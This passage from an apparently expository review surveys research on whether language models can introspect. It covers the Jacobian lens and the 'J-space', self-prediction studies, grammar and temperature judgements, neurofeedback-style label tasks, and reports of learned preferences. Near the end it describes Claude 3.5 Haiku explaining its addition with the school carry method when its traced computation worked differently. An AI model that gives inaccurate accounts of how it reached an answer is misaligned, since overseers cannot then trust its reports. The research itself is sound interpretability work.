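Some of the contrast may still come from differences between the experiments. Rubin and colleagues got their best result by injecting at layer 0 and did far worse at layer 6, whereas Macar and colleagues injected at layers 19 to 25 in OLMo. Rubin and colleagues also compared the scores of nine digits, while Macar and colleagues graded free text from a base model that had not been trained for conversation. A fair comparison would use the nine-sentence prompt for both questions, alter a sentence at layer 0 in half of the trials, and compare the base model's scores for "yes" and "no".

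## Which internal contents can be put into words

Information can reach the last layer of a network without coming out as a word, as the injected pain state did in Llama and Qwen models. Two studies from 2026 suggest that such a state may be in the wrong format or appear in too late a layer. Researchers at Anthropic found that models mostly report what they represent in one particular format, and that most of their activity is not in that format. Atkinson and colleagues found that their model began to describe its own preferences correctly as those preferences moved to earlier layers.

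### The Jacobian lens

Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic described the format in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. To find it, they built the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an intermediate state favours. Unlike the logit lens, which treats the remaining layers as if they added nothing, the Jacobian lens estimates their average effect on the state.

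A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if someone slightly changed each number in the stream at layer $\ell$. The lens averages many such tables:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

where $t$ is the position of the state and $t'$ is that position or any later one. The average covers a thousand texts of 128 tokens each. It gives one matrix per layer, which stands in for all the layers above:

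$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens.

Averaging the Jacobian over many texts separates a state's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one text. For example, in the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", strengthening "spider" in the state makes "8" a more likely answer, so a Jacobian from this prompt alone would link the spider direction with "8". Few other texts involve counting legs, so across a thousand texts, the effect most likely to remain is a tendency to output "spider" at some point. Gurnee and colleagues call representations with such a general tendency verbalizable. They contrast their method with the tuned lens, which learns to predict the model's final output from each layer and tends to show the answer rather than the intermediate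 steps.

Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a J-lens vector, the direction for one token in the vocabulary. There are more of these vectors than the stream has dimensions, so sums of enough of them can produce almost any state. The J-space therefore allows only a few at a time, in positive amounts:

$$\Big\{\sum_{i \in S} c_i v_i \;:\; |S| \le k,\; c_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

Here $v_i$ is the J-lens vector for token $i$, and $k$ is usually no more than 25. A state's J-space component is the point in this set closest to the state, and the remainder lies outside the J-space. A state that combines the "spider" vector with a smaller amount of the "legs" vector belongs to the J-space, but one that takes hundreds of token vectors to reconstruct does not.

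By this measure, the J-space holds little of what a model computes. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in activations beyond what random directions would explain. The researchers also split the activations into about a million learned features. Leaving aside features that only trigger the next word, at most about 15 per cent of these lined up with a few J-lens vectors. Many of the others track details such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

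### Reports follow a small part of each concept

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" appeared in the lens just before the answer. When they replaced the soccer component with an equal amount of "Rugby", the model said "Rugby". This is weak evidence on its own, because they had built the lens to find directions that influence words.

A better test starts from vectors made without the lens. The researchers made concept vectors by Lindsey's method and split each into its J-space component, which carried only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled both parts to the same length before using them, so neither had an advantage in size. They ran a similar test on two-step questions, such as the one about the spider, where the model must first work out an unspoken concept. Replacing the unspoken concept "spider" with "ant"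 changes the answer from 8 to 6.

| What the researchers exchanged | Naming an item: new item among the top five answers | Two-step question: answer changes to match |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held fixed | No effect | 6% |

For the last row, they kept the relevant J-lens coordinates at their usual values so later layers could not rebuild the new concept in the J-space. Most of the remainder's effect disappeared, which suggests the remainder had worked through the J-space.

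The same division appeared with injected thoughts. The J-space component led the model to name the concept nearly as often as a pure J-lens vector did, while the remainder rarely did, even at several times the strength. This may help explain why, in Zou and colleagues' experiments, the size of a change mattered less than how well it matched the heads that read it. The unreported pain state might also have a large component that a probe can read and very little that leads the model to produce a word.

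Some attention heads specialise in passing on this format. Gurnee and colleagues selected the 1 per cent of heads in the relevant layers that carried J-lens vectors most strongly and with the least distortion. With these heads switched off, the model named a concept injected in the user's turn 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not lower this rate. Switching off the selected heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 per cent of positions in ordinary text, so they matter far more for naming the concept than for fluent writing. The reply had to get the concept from earlier positions, so these heads are probably part of how the model names it, but the test did not cover whether the model detects the injection.

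### Holding a thought on request

Models can put concepts into the J-space when a prompt asks them to, as Sonnet 4.5 did when it worked out $3^2 - 2$ while copying a sentence. This control is crude, since just mentioning a concept in the prompt worked almost as well as asking the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept hardly reduced its presence below the level that mentioning it produced, while calling the concept irrelevant reduced it more.

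Such instructions seem to change the verbalizable format and little else. When the researchers showed the model JavaScript code and asked it to imagine that the code was Python, "Python" rose in the lens by several standard deviations. A probe for Python code, with its J-space component removed, barely moved, although real Python code shifted such a probe strongly. So the model could accurately describe what it is imagining while the rest of its processing still treats the code as JavaScript.

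A possible second-order representation appeared when a model failed to suppress a thought. Gurnee and colleagues told the model not to think about something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, while it copied a sentence. The forbidden concept nearly always appeared in the lens. In the post-trained model, words beginning with "fail" also appeared in 93 per cent of trials and "damn" in 82 per cent, compared with 17 and 30 per cent in the base model. Neither appeared when the instruction was to think about the concept. This looks like an assessment of the model's own thinking, since it copied the text perfectly. But the researchers call this interpretation speculative, because the prohibition itself might bring up these words whether or not the suppression fails. Trials in which the suppression succeeded would help to distinguish these explanations.

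### What the model does without it

A model can use information without having it in a form it can report until someone asks about it. In text with lines of equal length, Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at about the right column, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When asked how long a line was, the model answered "46", and numbers appeared in the lens at many positions. The researchers then replaced every number in the forties with the corresponding number in the sixties. This changed the answer to "65", but the same replacement did not move the line breaks.

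The reported count and the count that controls the line breaks can therefore differ. The reported length is normally correct, presumably because both counts come from the same earlier processing. But the report depends on a version of the count that the model forms to answer the question, and changing that version doesn't affect the line breaks. So even a correct answer is not a direct reading of the count that controls them.

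While Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens whatever the task was. When "Spanish" was swapped for "French", the model said the language was French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into it. So a word's presence in the lens does not show that the current task depends on it.

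To see what needs the J-space in general, the researchers removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every position, across a range of layers. They spared words that the model was about to say. At the heaviest setting:

- Accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero.
- Multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements and finding answers in a given text were almost unaffected.
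- Translation, summaries, analogies and sonnets became worse than those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.
- Mathematics problems suffered much less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks a model can still do after the removal as automatic and the others as flexible, but they have no way to predict which group a new task will fall into. Calling a task "automatic" because the model can still do it does not explain why it can.

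After a milder removal, Sonnet 4.5 still wrote fluently when asked for its stream of consciousness, but in a more detached and mechanical way. The same change occurred when it described someone opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The removal therefore seems to affect how the model writes about experience in general. The result is weak evidence about whether its reports about itself draw on an inner experience in the J-space, or whether they are accurate.

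### How much fits, and where

Typically about 25 J-lens vectors are active at one position in one layer, but many are near-synonyms. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at any given comma across all the relevant layers, and only one or two in a single layer. When the list came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared within the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. The model apparently represents the category through its members rather than storing the list.

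Competition was strongest when one of the tasks required calculation. Two concepts shared a position about as often as expected by chance, but a concept rarely shared one with the answer to an arithmetic problem. The answer ranked first in the lens somewhere in the reply in 72 per cent of trials with both tasks, down from 95 per cent when the model had only the arithmetic to do.

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space operates from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way up the network. Below that range the lens produces mostly noise, and above it mainly the next token. In the Qwen model that Pearson-Vogel and colleagues studied, information about an injected concept also fell in the last two layers. That drop may reflect the same shift from representing a concept to selecting the next token, but nobody has shown a connection.

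The lower boundary could be an artefact, since a single averaged matrix may be a poor approximation of so many remaining layers. The best evidence against this comes from an experiment that didn't use the lens. The researchers gave the model sentences in which the input for a country was a mixture of two countries in varying proportions. In the early layers, the state changed smoothly with the mixture. From about 38 per cent depth, it jumped from one country to the other once the mixture crossed a threshold. This shows that something in the model changes at that depth, but not whether earlier layers hold contents that the model could put into words.

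### What the lens can miss or distort

The lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, so it shows "blackmail" as "black", and a reader has to recognise "prompt" and "injection" as parts of one idea. It also doesn't show how concepts are related, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" appear only as a list. Some lists make no sense. When the researchers swapped one item for another in simple factual questions, such as "France" for "China" in questions about capitals and languages, 42 of 48 swaps between countries changed the answer as expected, but none of 48 between numbers did. Either the model handles small numbers outside the J-space, or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

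To partly fix this, the researchers made directions for about 12,700 whole words by averaging the states just before each word. These directions worked about equally well for single-token and multi-token concepts. But they sometimes gave the final answer instead of the intermediate steps, as the tuned lens does.

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), an independent study, finds that the strongest effects in the Jacobian are those on outputs at or near the same position and those involving a few particular positions. It treats the rest as noise and proposes leaving it out of the average. If the rest is noise, the lens may describe what a state contributes to the next few words better than what the model could say much later. This would matter for reports, which often come long after the state. However, Gurnee and colleagues got broadly similar results when they counted only effects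 on the current position, so their main findings don't depend on measuring distant effects well.

*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that the words are a translation of a structure that does not itself consist of words. Any matrix can be broken down into modes, each of which turns one input direction into one output direction with a certain strength. The J-lens vector for a token $q$ is then

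$$v_q = J_\ell^{\top} w_q = \sum_i \sigma_i\,\langle u_i, w_q\rangle\, r_i$$

where $r_i$ and $u_i$ are the input and output directions of mode $i$, $\sigma_i$ is its strength, and $w_q$ is the token's row in the unembedding. Each J-lens vector mixes many modes, and two tokens that match the same strong modes get similar vectors. The names in a list thus depend partly on the vocabulary, and the underlying representation need not divide into the same units.

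*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) tests how far these findings generalise by applying the lens to models that run the same layers several times. In one, Ouro-2.6B, the lens showed the language of a passage more readily when the task needed it. In a version fine-tuned for reasoning, the lens showed the language equally clearly whether or not the task needed it. This is a single observation, but it suggests that further training can change what enters the J-space. The paper also found a steady rise in J-space content with depth, but this occurred only because some layers were closer to the lens's target layer.

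Anthropic invited outside experts to respond. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Stanislas Dehaene, Lionel Naccache and colleagues are largely favourable and call the finding a landmark. Dehaene and Naccache are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared store that many brain processes can read. They had objected that a draft did not show the sudden, all-or-nothing entry that their theory predicts, and the researchers then added analyses, including the mixed-country test. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues also point out that a transformer lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain. Another reply, by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, includes an independent replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

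In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long are more cautious about the word "workspace". They accept that the paper identifies a privileged set of representations that models can report and reason with, but they are less sure that these form one unified system, with shared rules for what gets in and shared effects on everything else. The lens selects directions for their influence on later output, so their wide effects inside the model are unsurprising, and each direction could produce its effects through a separate mechanism. The weaker claim, that there is such a privileged set, is the one that matters for introspection, because a content can be reportable due to its format even if reportable contents don't all belong to a single system.

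### The right content in the wrong layer

Even within the J-space, what a representation does depends on its layer. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a sentence that implied France without naming it, and asked it either to name the country or to name a different one. Removing "France" from the last layers of the J-space's range made the model less likely to say it in both cases. Removing it from the first layers had almost no effect on the model's ability to name France when asked to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. The model seems to use the early representation to avoid saying the word.

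Atkinson and colleagues found a larger effect of place in a model that learned preferences and then had to describe them. Building on earlier work by Plunkett and others, they trained Qwen3-32B to choose on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. For each character they drew five random weights $p_i$ and scored each option $x$ by

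$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\,\frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

where $a_i^{\min}$ and $a_i^{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values of attribute $i$. During training the model saw only which option was right, never the weights. In separate conversations, the researchers then asked it how heavily it had weighted each attribute, from −100 to 100. The model could not work out the weights from earlier choices in the text, and common sense was no help because the weights were random.

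The researchers also estimated the weights that the model's choices implied. They compared these with the intended weights, to measure how well it had learned to choose, and with the weights it reported, to measure how well it described itself. Both measures are correlations:

| | Checkpoint 1000 | Checkpoint 3000 |
|---|---|---|
| Choices match the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Reports match the choices | 0.25 | 0.83 |

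At the first checkpoint, the model already chose well but could hardly describe how it chose. By the second, its choices were slightly better and its reports were much better, although none of its training examples had required a report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never learned to describe their choices. The 4B and 8B models' reports tended to contradict their choices, and Atkinson and colleagues cannot fully explain why.

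The researchers looked for the difference in the adapters, small sets of extra weights that they had trained in every layer while leaving the original model unchanged. When they removed the adapters layer by layer, the later checkpoint lost its preferences five to six layers earlier than the first, so the information had apparently moved to earlier layers. To test whether this improves reports, they trained the 40-layer Qwen3-14B, which does not learn to report when they train all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers produced much more accurate reports. Training only later layers never did, so the improvement can't come just from having fewer weights to train. This is the strongest evidence that a preference's location affects how accurately the model reports it, because the researchers controlled where the preference could form.

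### Do choices and reports share a cause?

Accurate reports could still come from a causal bypass, if training had stored one copy of a preference to guide choices and another to guide reports. To check, Atkinson and colleagues trained pairs of small adapters on new characters, with one adapter in each pair on top of the earlier checkpoint and the other on top of the later one. They kept 32 pairs in which both adapters chose well but only the one on the later checkpoint reported accurately. For each adapter, they estimated how much each part contributed to choices and to reports.

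In the accurate reporters, the adapter's contributions to both reports and choices peaked at layer 38 of 64. In the inaccurate ones, its contributions to reports also peaked at layer 38, but its contributions to choices peaked 11 layers later, at layer 49.

Comparing the two sets of contributions part by part gives a similarity score, which is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and 0 if the two patterns are unrelated. The accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08 (95 per cent confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). To test causation, the researchers switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same share of the effect.

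These results support grounding, because choices and reports depend partly on the same weights, and the measure does not require anyone to understand the report. But with a score of 0.34, much of the mechanism could still be separate, and the two groups overlap. An accurate reporter with a low score might be right for an unrelated reason. Within checkpoint 1000, characters with higher scores also had slightly more accurate reports, but the correlation was only 0.197. The method can therefore distinguish groups of models but cannot show whether a single report is grounded. In a partial repetition with Google's Gemma-4, only the 31-billion-parameter version learned to report accurately. Its preferences were also in early layers, but its reports did not lag behind its choices as Qwen's had.

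The layer numbers fit the depth limit on attention, since layer 38 cannot use what layer 49 computes at the same position or an earlier one. If the model computes descriptions of its preferences around layer 38, a preference that takes effect at layer 49 arrives too late to inform them, even though fifteen layers remain for choosing between A and B. By the proportions found in Sonnet 4.5, layer 49 would still be well inside the range where the J-space operates. Information therefore has to arrive before the particular computation that needs it, even when it is in a generally suitable part of the network.

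Atkinson and colleagues hypothesize that early storage explains why reports improve, but they do not know what causes the shift. Another of their results is consistent with this hypothesis. When Qwen3-32B reasoned in writing before answering, its reports matched its choices fairly well throughout training, without the early collapse seen when it answered directly. Written reasoning gets around the depth limit, so it could make up for a preference that forms too high in the network. But the model could also have tried out a few choices in writing and inferred its weights from them, as any reader of that reasoning could.

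## Reports about ordinary, unaltered computation

Atkinson and colleagues trained random preferences into their model, and researchers in the concept-injection experiments also inserted the state the model was meant to report. But most questions people ask a model about itself concern unaltered processing, such as how it reached an answer or how sure it is. These reports are harder to test because, without an intervention, the model might infer a correct one from the text alone. Researchers therefore compare the model with an outside predictor that sees only the text, usually a second model or a simple classifier. If the predictor does just as well, the report is no evidence that the model read its own state.

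### Predicting its own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, asked models to predict a property of their own response to a prompt without first producing the response. A typical question quoted the beginning of a sentence and asked for the second character of the text the model would write next. Other questions asked whether the model's next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The questions asked for a property because a model asked for the whole response could ignore the words "suppose you were asked" and simply respond to the prompt. The models had to answer immediately, without written reasoning.

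Untrained models did about as well as someone who always gives the most common answer to that type of question. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on about 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and fine-tuned a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They tested both on kinds of prompts that the training had not included:

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
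|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicts itself better than the other model predicts it, so the difference cannot come from one model being more capable. More examples did not close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent after 10,000 examples.

Two further results suggest that the models' self-predictions drew on more than their training examples. If a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60 per cent of the time, "bear" 30 per cent and "bat" 10 per cent, it should predict a 70 per cent chance that the second letter of its answer will be "a". The training examples contained only the most likely answer, yet on this task training cut Llama's average error in such probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7. The second model's error was still 21.3 after its training. In the other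 experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o again on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which changed its behaviour. Its self-predictions then matched its new behaviour in 35.4 per cent of cases and its old behaviour in 21.7 per cent, although the new training included no examples of self-prediction.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. Given "Near the summits of Mount", it first works out internally that it would continue with "Fuji", and later layers then extract the "u". This would explain why the predictions follow a change in behaviour, since the same weights produce both. It would also explain why the models failed at predicting the sentiment of a film review or the main character of a story they would write, because a long text does not fit into the computation before a single token. They could not predict the length of their responses either. (Length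 may be difficult for other reasons too. According to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cannot tell how long its own reasoning was, even though it has written that reasoning out.)

Self-simulation does not require a monitoring mechanism. The model has to find an unspoken word and compute something from it, as in the question about the spider's legs, but here the word is its own answer. It may retrieve that word from an earlier position, since it normally computes a likely continuation while reading the quoted prompt, and later positions can attend to the lower-layer part of that computation. Binder and colleagues did not trace the mechanism, so this is a guess. Either way, the model is using an internal state to predict what it would do, which is much less than knowing why it would do it.

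Whether this amounts to privileged access depends on who counts as an outsider. Anyone who can run the model can send it the prompt and read the answer. This takes about as much computation as asking for a self-prediction and is far more accurate, since the self-prediction is right only half the time. On a strict reading, self-prediction therefore fails the definition that Song and colleagues proposed in their paper on temperature. They still cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access, presumably because they have in mind an outsider who cannot run the model.

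A second objection is that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. GPT-4o and Llama learned from different data and may associate different words with "Mount", so each may imitate the other poorly even after thousands of examples. Lindsey accepts that a model predicts itself better than other models predict it, and attributes this to the model's access to its own learned abstractions, but does not think the results show any awareness of its own processing.

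The advantage also disappears for some kinds of behaviour. When Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether a hint or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" would sway it, it was right 74.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5 per cent of the time. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports the same for a related task, in which models judge claims about how a different prompt would change their answers. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each improved a lot with training, but a model trained on the other's behaviour did equally well. How easily a user sways a model may follow patterns that any model can learn from examples, whereas the next word after "Mount" depends on details of one model's weights.

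*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures how much an explanation of a model's answer helps other models predict that model's behaviour. Explanations from the model itself helped more than explanations from models in other families, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage could come from the model seeing its own written reasoning, but the Gemma 3 models, which do not write such reasoning, also had it. The objection about resemblance applies here, because the other models that wrote explanations all came from different families. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) criticises Binder's control for another reason, which is that an imitator trained on a limited number of examples is a weak comparison. It uses other models' behaviour as its baseline and concludes, in the words of its subtitle, that what models say about themselves "is generic".

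### Judgements of grammar and guesses about temperature

The way to deal with resemblance is to compare a model with near-copies of itself. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, did this with 21 open-weight models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters, including versions of OLMo-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. They used pairs of sentences in which one is grammatical and the other is not. A model has an implicit preference between the two sentences, which anyone with access to its output probabilities can calculate:

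$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

They also asked the model directly, with questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?", and measured how strongly it favoured one answer over the other. If a model uses its own probabilities when it answers, its stated preferences should match those probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a near-copy.

Most models judged sentence pairs accurately, both in their stated preferences and in the preferences implied by their probabilities, but the correlation between the two across pairs never exceeded 0.25. A model's statements predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a version trained from different starting weights. They predicted unrelated models' probabilities slightly less well, but after the researchers accounted for how similar the models' probabilities were, a model's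 statements had no special advantage in predicting its own.

The obvious explanation is that the models answered from what they had learned about English grammar, including explicit rules and discussions of correct usage. The question was about good English, not the model's own probabilities, so a model with access to those probabilities would have had little reason to use them. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. The researchers asked models which of two words better continued a text, and some of the texts were nonsense sentences or random sequences of words. These texts have no correct continuation, so knowledge of English is less of a substitute for the model's own preference. Models still had no advantage in describing themselves.

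The null result is also less surprising because a sentence's probability is computed at the final layer, and later positions have no access to that layer's output. A model asked about a sentence it has just processed would have to reconstruct the probability from lower layers. Song and colleagues therefore tested a state that is especially hard for later positions to access, and a model that fails this test could still have access to an interpretation or plan formed in its middle layers. The study still shows that high accuracy on questions about grammar is not evidence of introspection. Song and colleagues note that they tested only open-weight models without special training, and that a larger model might do better.

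The dispute about sampling temperature concerns an even less accessible quantity. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini to estimate its temperature, it usually denied having one, and it sometimes took the question to be about body temperature. It began to give correct answers when they had it write a sentence and then judge the temperature from that sentence. At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains, called its opening whimsical and answered "HIGH". Comșa and Shanahan chose these examples to illustrate a definition and did not measure how often the model was right.

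In tests by Song and colleagues, models judged the sampling temperature by the style of the sentence and did no better than guessing. Three of the four models also reported a high temperature more often after writing about fictional creatures than after writing about elephants.

Comșa and Shanahan argue that a model could write and judge such a sentence in a hidden monologue, so that the user sees only the conclusion. Hiding the text would make the report look more like human introspection, but it would not give the model better evidence. They also note that one model can take over another's conversation and continue as if it had written the earlier replies. If the second model estimated its temperature from those replies, it would be describing the first model's setting. Some of their discussion therefore supports the case for requiring privileged access.

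### Labels that come from activations

Other researchers have tried to make the internal state itself the thing a model must report. In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025) borrow the idea of neurofeedback, in which people see a live measurement of their brain activity and learn to influence it. They gave Llama and Qwen models first-person sentences about moral and immoral acts. For each sentence they averaged the model's activations $h_t$ in one layer over the $T$ tokens, projected the average onto a chosen direction $w$, and turned the result into a label:

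$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \; w \cdot \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t > c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $c$ is a cut-off. The prompt then showed the model a series of sentences with their labels and asked for the label of a new one, without explaining what the labels meant.

Accuracy improved with more examples and was highest when $w$ was the direction that best separated moral from immoral sentences. It was lower for the leading principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and lowest for components that account for little of the variation. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can monitor a limited "metacognitive space" within their activations.

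But a model could succeed without monitoring anything. If most sentences with label 1 describe cruelty, the model can notice this from the words, as a human reader could. *Can LLMs Introspect?* tests for this in two ways. First, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels before fitting the direction $w$. The resulting direction in the model's activations is just as real as the original but has no link to morality. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. Second, they trained linear classifiers on the words' initial encodings, before any layer had processed them. Given the same number of examples as the model, these classifiers predicted the labels for the first principal component at least as well as the model did.

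The two controls have different weaknesses. The first uses a direction fitted to shuffled labels, which is arbitrary. The J-space experiments suggest that models can put only a small part of their activity into words, so a model could fail to report an arbitrary direction and still read a more meaningful one. The second control shows that the words in the text are sufficient for the task, but not that the model relied on them. Some function of the text always predicts the label in an unaltered run, so the important finding is that a very simple function does. Together, the controls show that the original result can be explained without introspection, but not that the models are incapable of it.

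Ji-An and colleagues also asked models to write sentences that would produce a given label, and the activations moved in the right direction. Singh and colleagues object that writing a kinder or crueller sentence has the same effect, and it is already known that models can choose what they write. *In-Context Neurofeedback* likewise finds that the earlier results do not rule out superficial strategies. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates three explanations. The model could choose sentences by inferring from the conversation which ones score well, choose them by consulting its own activations, or change how it processes a sentence regardless of who wrote it. Having another model write the sentences rules out the second explanation, so the experiment can test for the third separately. As the title indicates, the control it found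 was limited.

### Which belief is stronger

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, chose a state with a less obvious connection to the words. Their prompts put a false claim in conflict with what the model knows, for example by attributing to an encyclopedia the claim that the capital of France is New York. The model reasons in writing and then answers. To measure how strongly "Paris" is present during the reasoning, they copy the state at one position and layer into a separate prompt that begins "Sure, I'll tell you about" and check whether the model goes on to mention Paris. The dominance of a belief $b$ in a reasoning text $g$ is the share of such checks that succeed:

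$$\mathrm{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L}\sum_{i}\sum_{\ell}\psi(h_i^{\ell}, b)$$

where $\psi$ is 1 if the model mentions the belief and 0 if it does not, $|g|$ is the number of positions and $L$ the number of layers.

The difference between the two beliefs' scores on this measure predicts the model's final answer in 90 per cent of cases, compared with 73.6 per cent for the logit lens. The researchers then sorted the scores into low, medium and high, gave the model 30 labelled questions and asked it to label new ones. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on the same labels but gave them only the unprocessed encodings of two names, such as "France" and "New York", without the question or the source of the false claim.

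| Predictor | Llama: true answer | Llama: false claim | Gemma: true answer | Gemma: false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Classifier, subject and false answer | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |
| Classifier, true and false answers | 49% | 57% | 55% | 48% |

Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up something as simple as how common a name is, since models recall facts about common names more reliably. The classifiers could learn from up to 450 examples and the model saw 30, so the comparison is not quite even. Still, it shows that the labels depend heavily on the names.

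The task has another limitation as a test of introspection. The score describes reasoning that the model wrote in an earlier run, but in the labelling task the model has to give a number immediately, without reasoning, so the state that the label describes is not present for it to read. At best, the model can predict how strong a belief would become if it started to reason, which makes the task closer to Binder's than it first appears.

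Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues injected a state associated with the false answer into Gemma while leaving the text unchanged. The share of trials in which Gemma rated that belief "high" rose from 17 to 47 per cent, while an unrelated state of the same size had little effect. The report clearly depends on something internal. However, the researchers acknowledge that the injection also changes the content the model is working with, and ordinary processing of that content could change the rating. This experiment also alters the computation, so it cannot show what happens when nobody intervenes.

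The other result is harder to dismiss. In the 356 of 1,000 cases where the two models' internal scores disagreed, each model predicted its own labels better than the other's. Both models were given the same names, so a general rule about common names cannot explain this. But the models may differ in which names they represent well. If Gemma has a strong representation of an obscure television network and Llama does not, each could label the question according to how strongly it represents the name. That would be a form of access to its own knowledge, though much simpler than monitoring a conflict between beliefs. Repeating the test with near-copies of each model, as Song, Mahowald and Hu did for grammar, would show how much of the advantage is due to resemblance between models.

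### Reporting what guides a decision

Learned decision weights avoid most of these shortcuts because the text contains no clues about what the weights are. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) developed the method in *Self-Interpretability* and applied it to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with 5,000 training choices. In one example, Macbeth chooses between flats that differ in ceiling height and other features. Atkinson and colleagues later used the same method on Qwen.

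The correlation between the reported weights and those implied by the models' choices was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, before fine-tuning, had almost no correlation with these weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense can't explain the result.

It remains unclear whether the model's report comes from observing the weights as it uses them. A person might know "I care a lot about natural light" without observing any particular decision. Similarly, fine-tuning on Macbeth's choices could have given the model a stored description of Macbeth's taste, which it repeats when asked. Plunkett and colleagues asked for reports while the model was supposedly considering two flats, to make the weights more prominent, but the weights were the same for every pair of flats, so a stored description and live monitoring would give the same answer. The researchers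 say they do not know whether the models introspected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises the same possibility of stored self-knowledge.

Atkinson and colleagues' later finding that choices and accurate reports share some of their mechanism is evidence against two entirely separate copies of a preference, one for choosing and one for reporting. But the model could use a single stored preference for both without any monitoring. Researchers could test this by changing how much a feature affects the model's choices during one conversation, for instance with a steering vector that makes ceilings matter less. The model's report should then change if it is based on the current decision, but would stay the same if it came from a stored description.

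Plunkett and colleagues also tested preferences that they had not trained. They asked the models to choose on behalf of 100 new characters, such as Jean Valjean, relying only on their existing ideas of what each character would want. Before any training in reporting, the correlations between reports and choices were 0.46 and 0.40. This test is closer to ordinary use than anything else in the study, but unlike the tests of trained preferences, it doesn't rule out that the reports came from common sense. A second model asked to guess the weights someone would use to choose a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean might do just as well.

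### Explaining a method, and knowing when to decline

The clearest failure concerns simple arithmetic. Ji-An and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model uses parallel paths. One estimates the sum, with a feature that responds to sums near 92, while another computes the last digit, 5. Together they give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, the model describes the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

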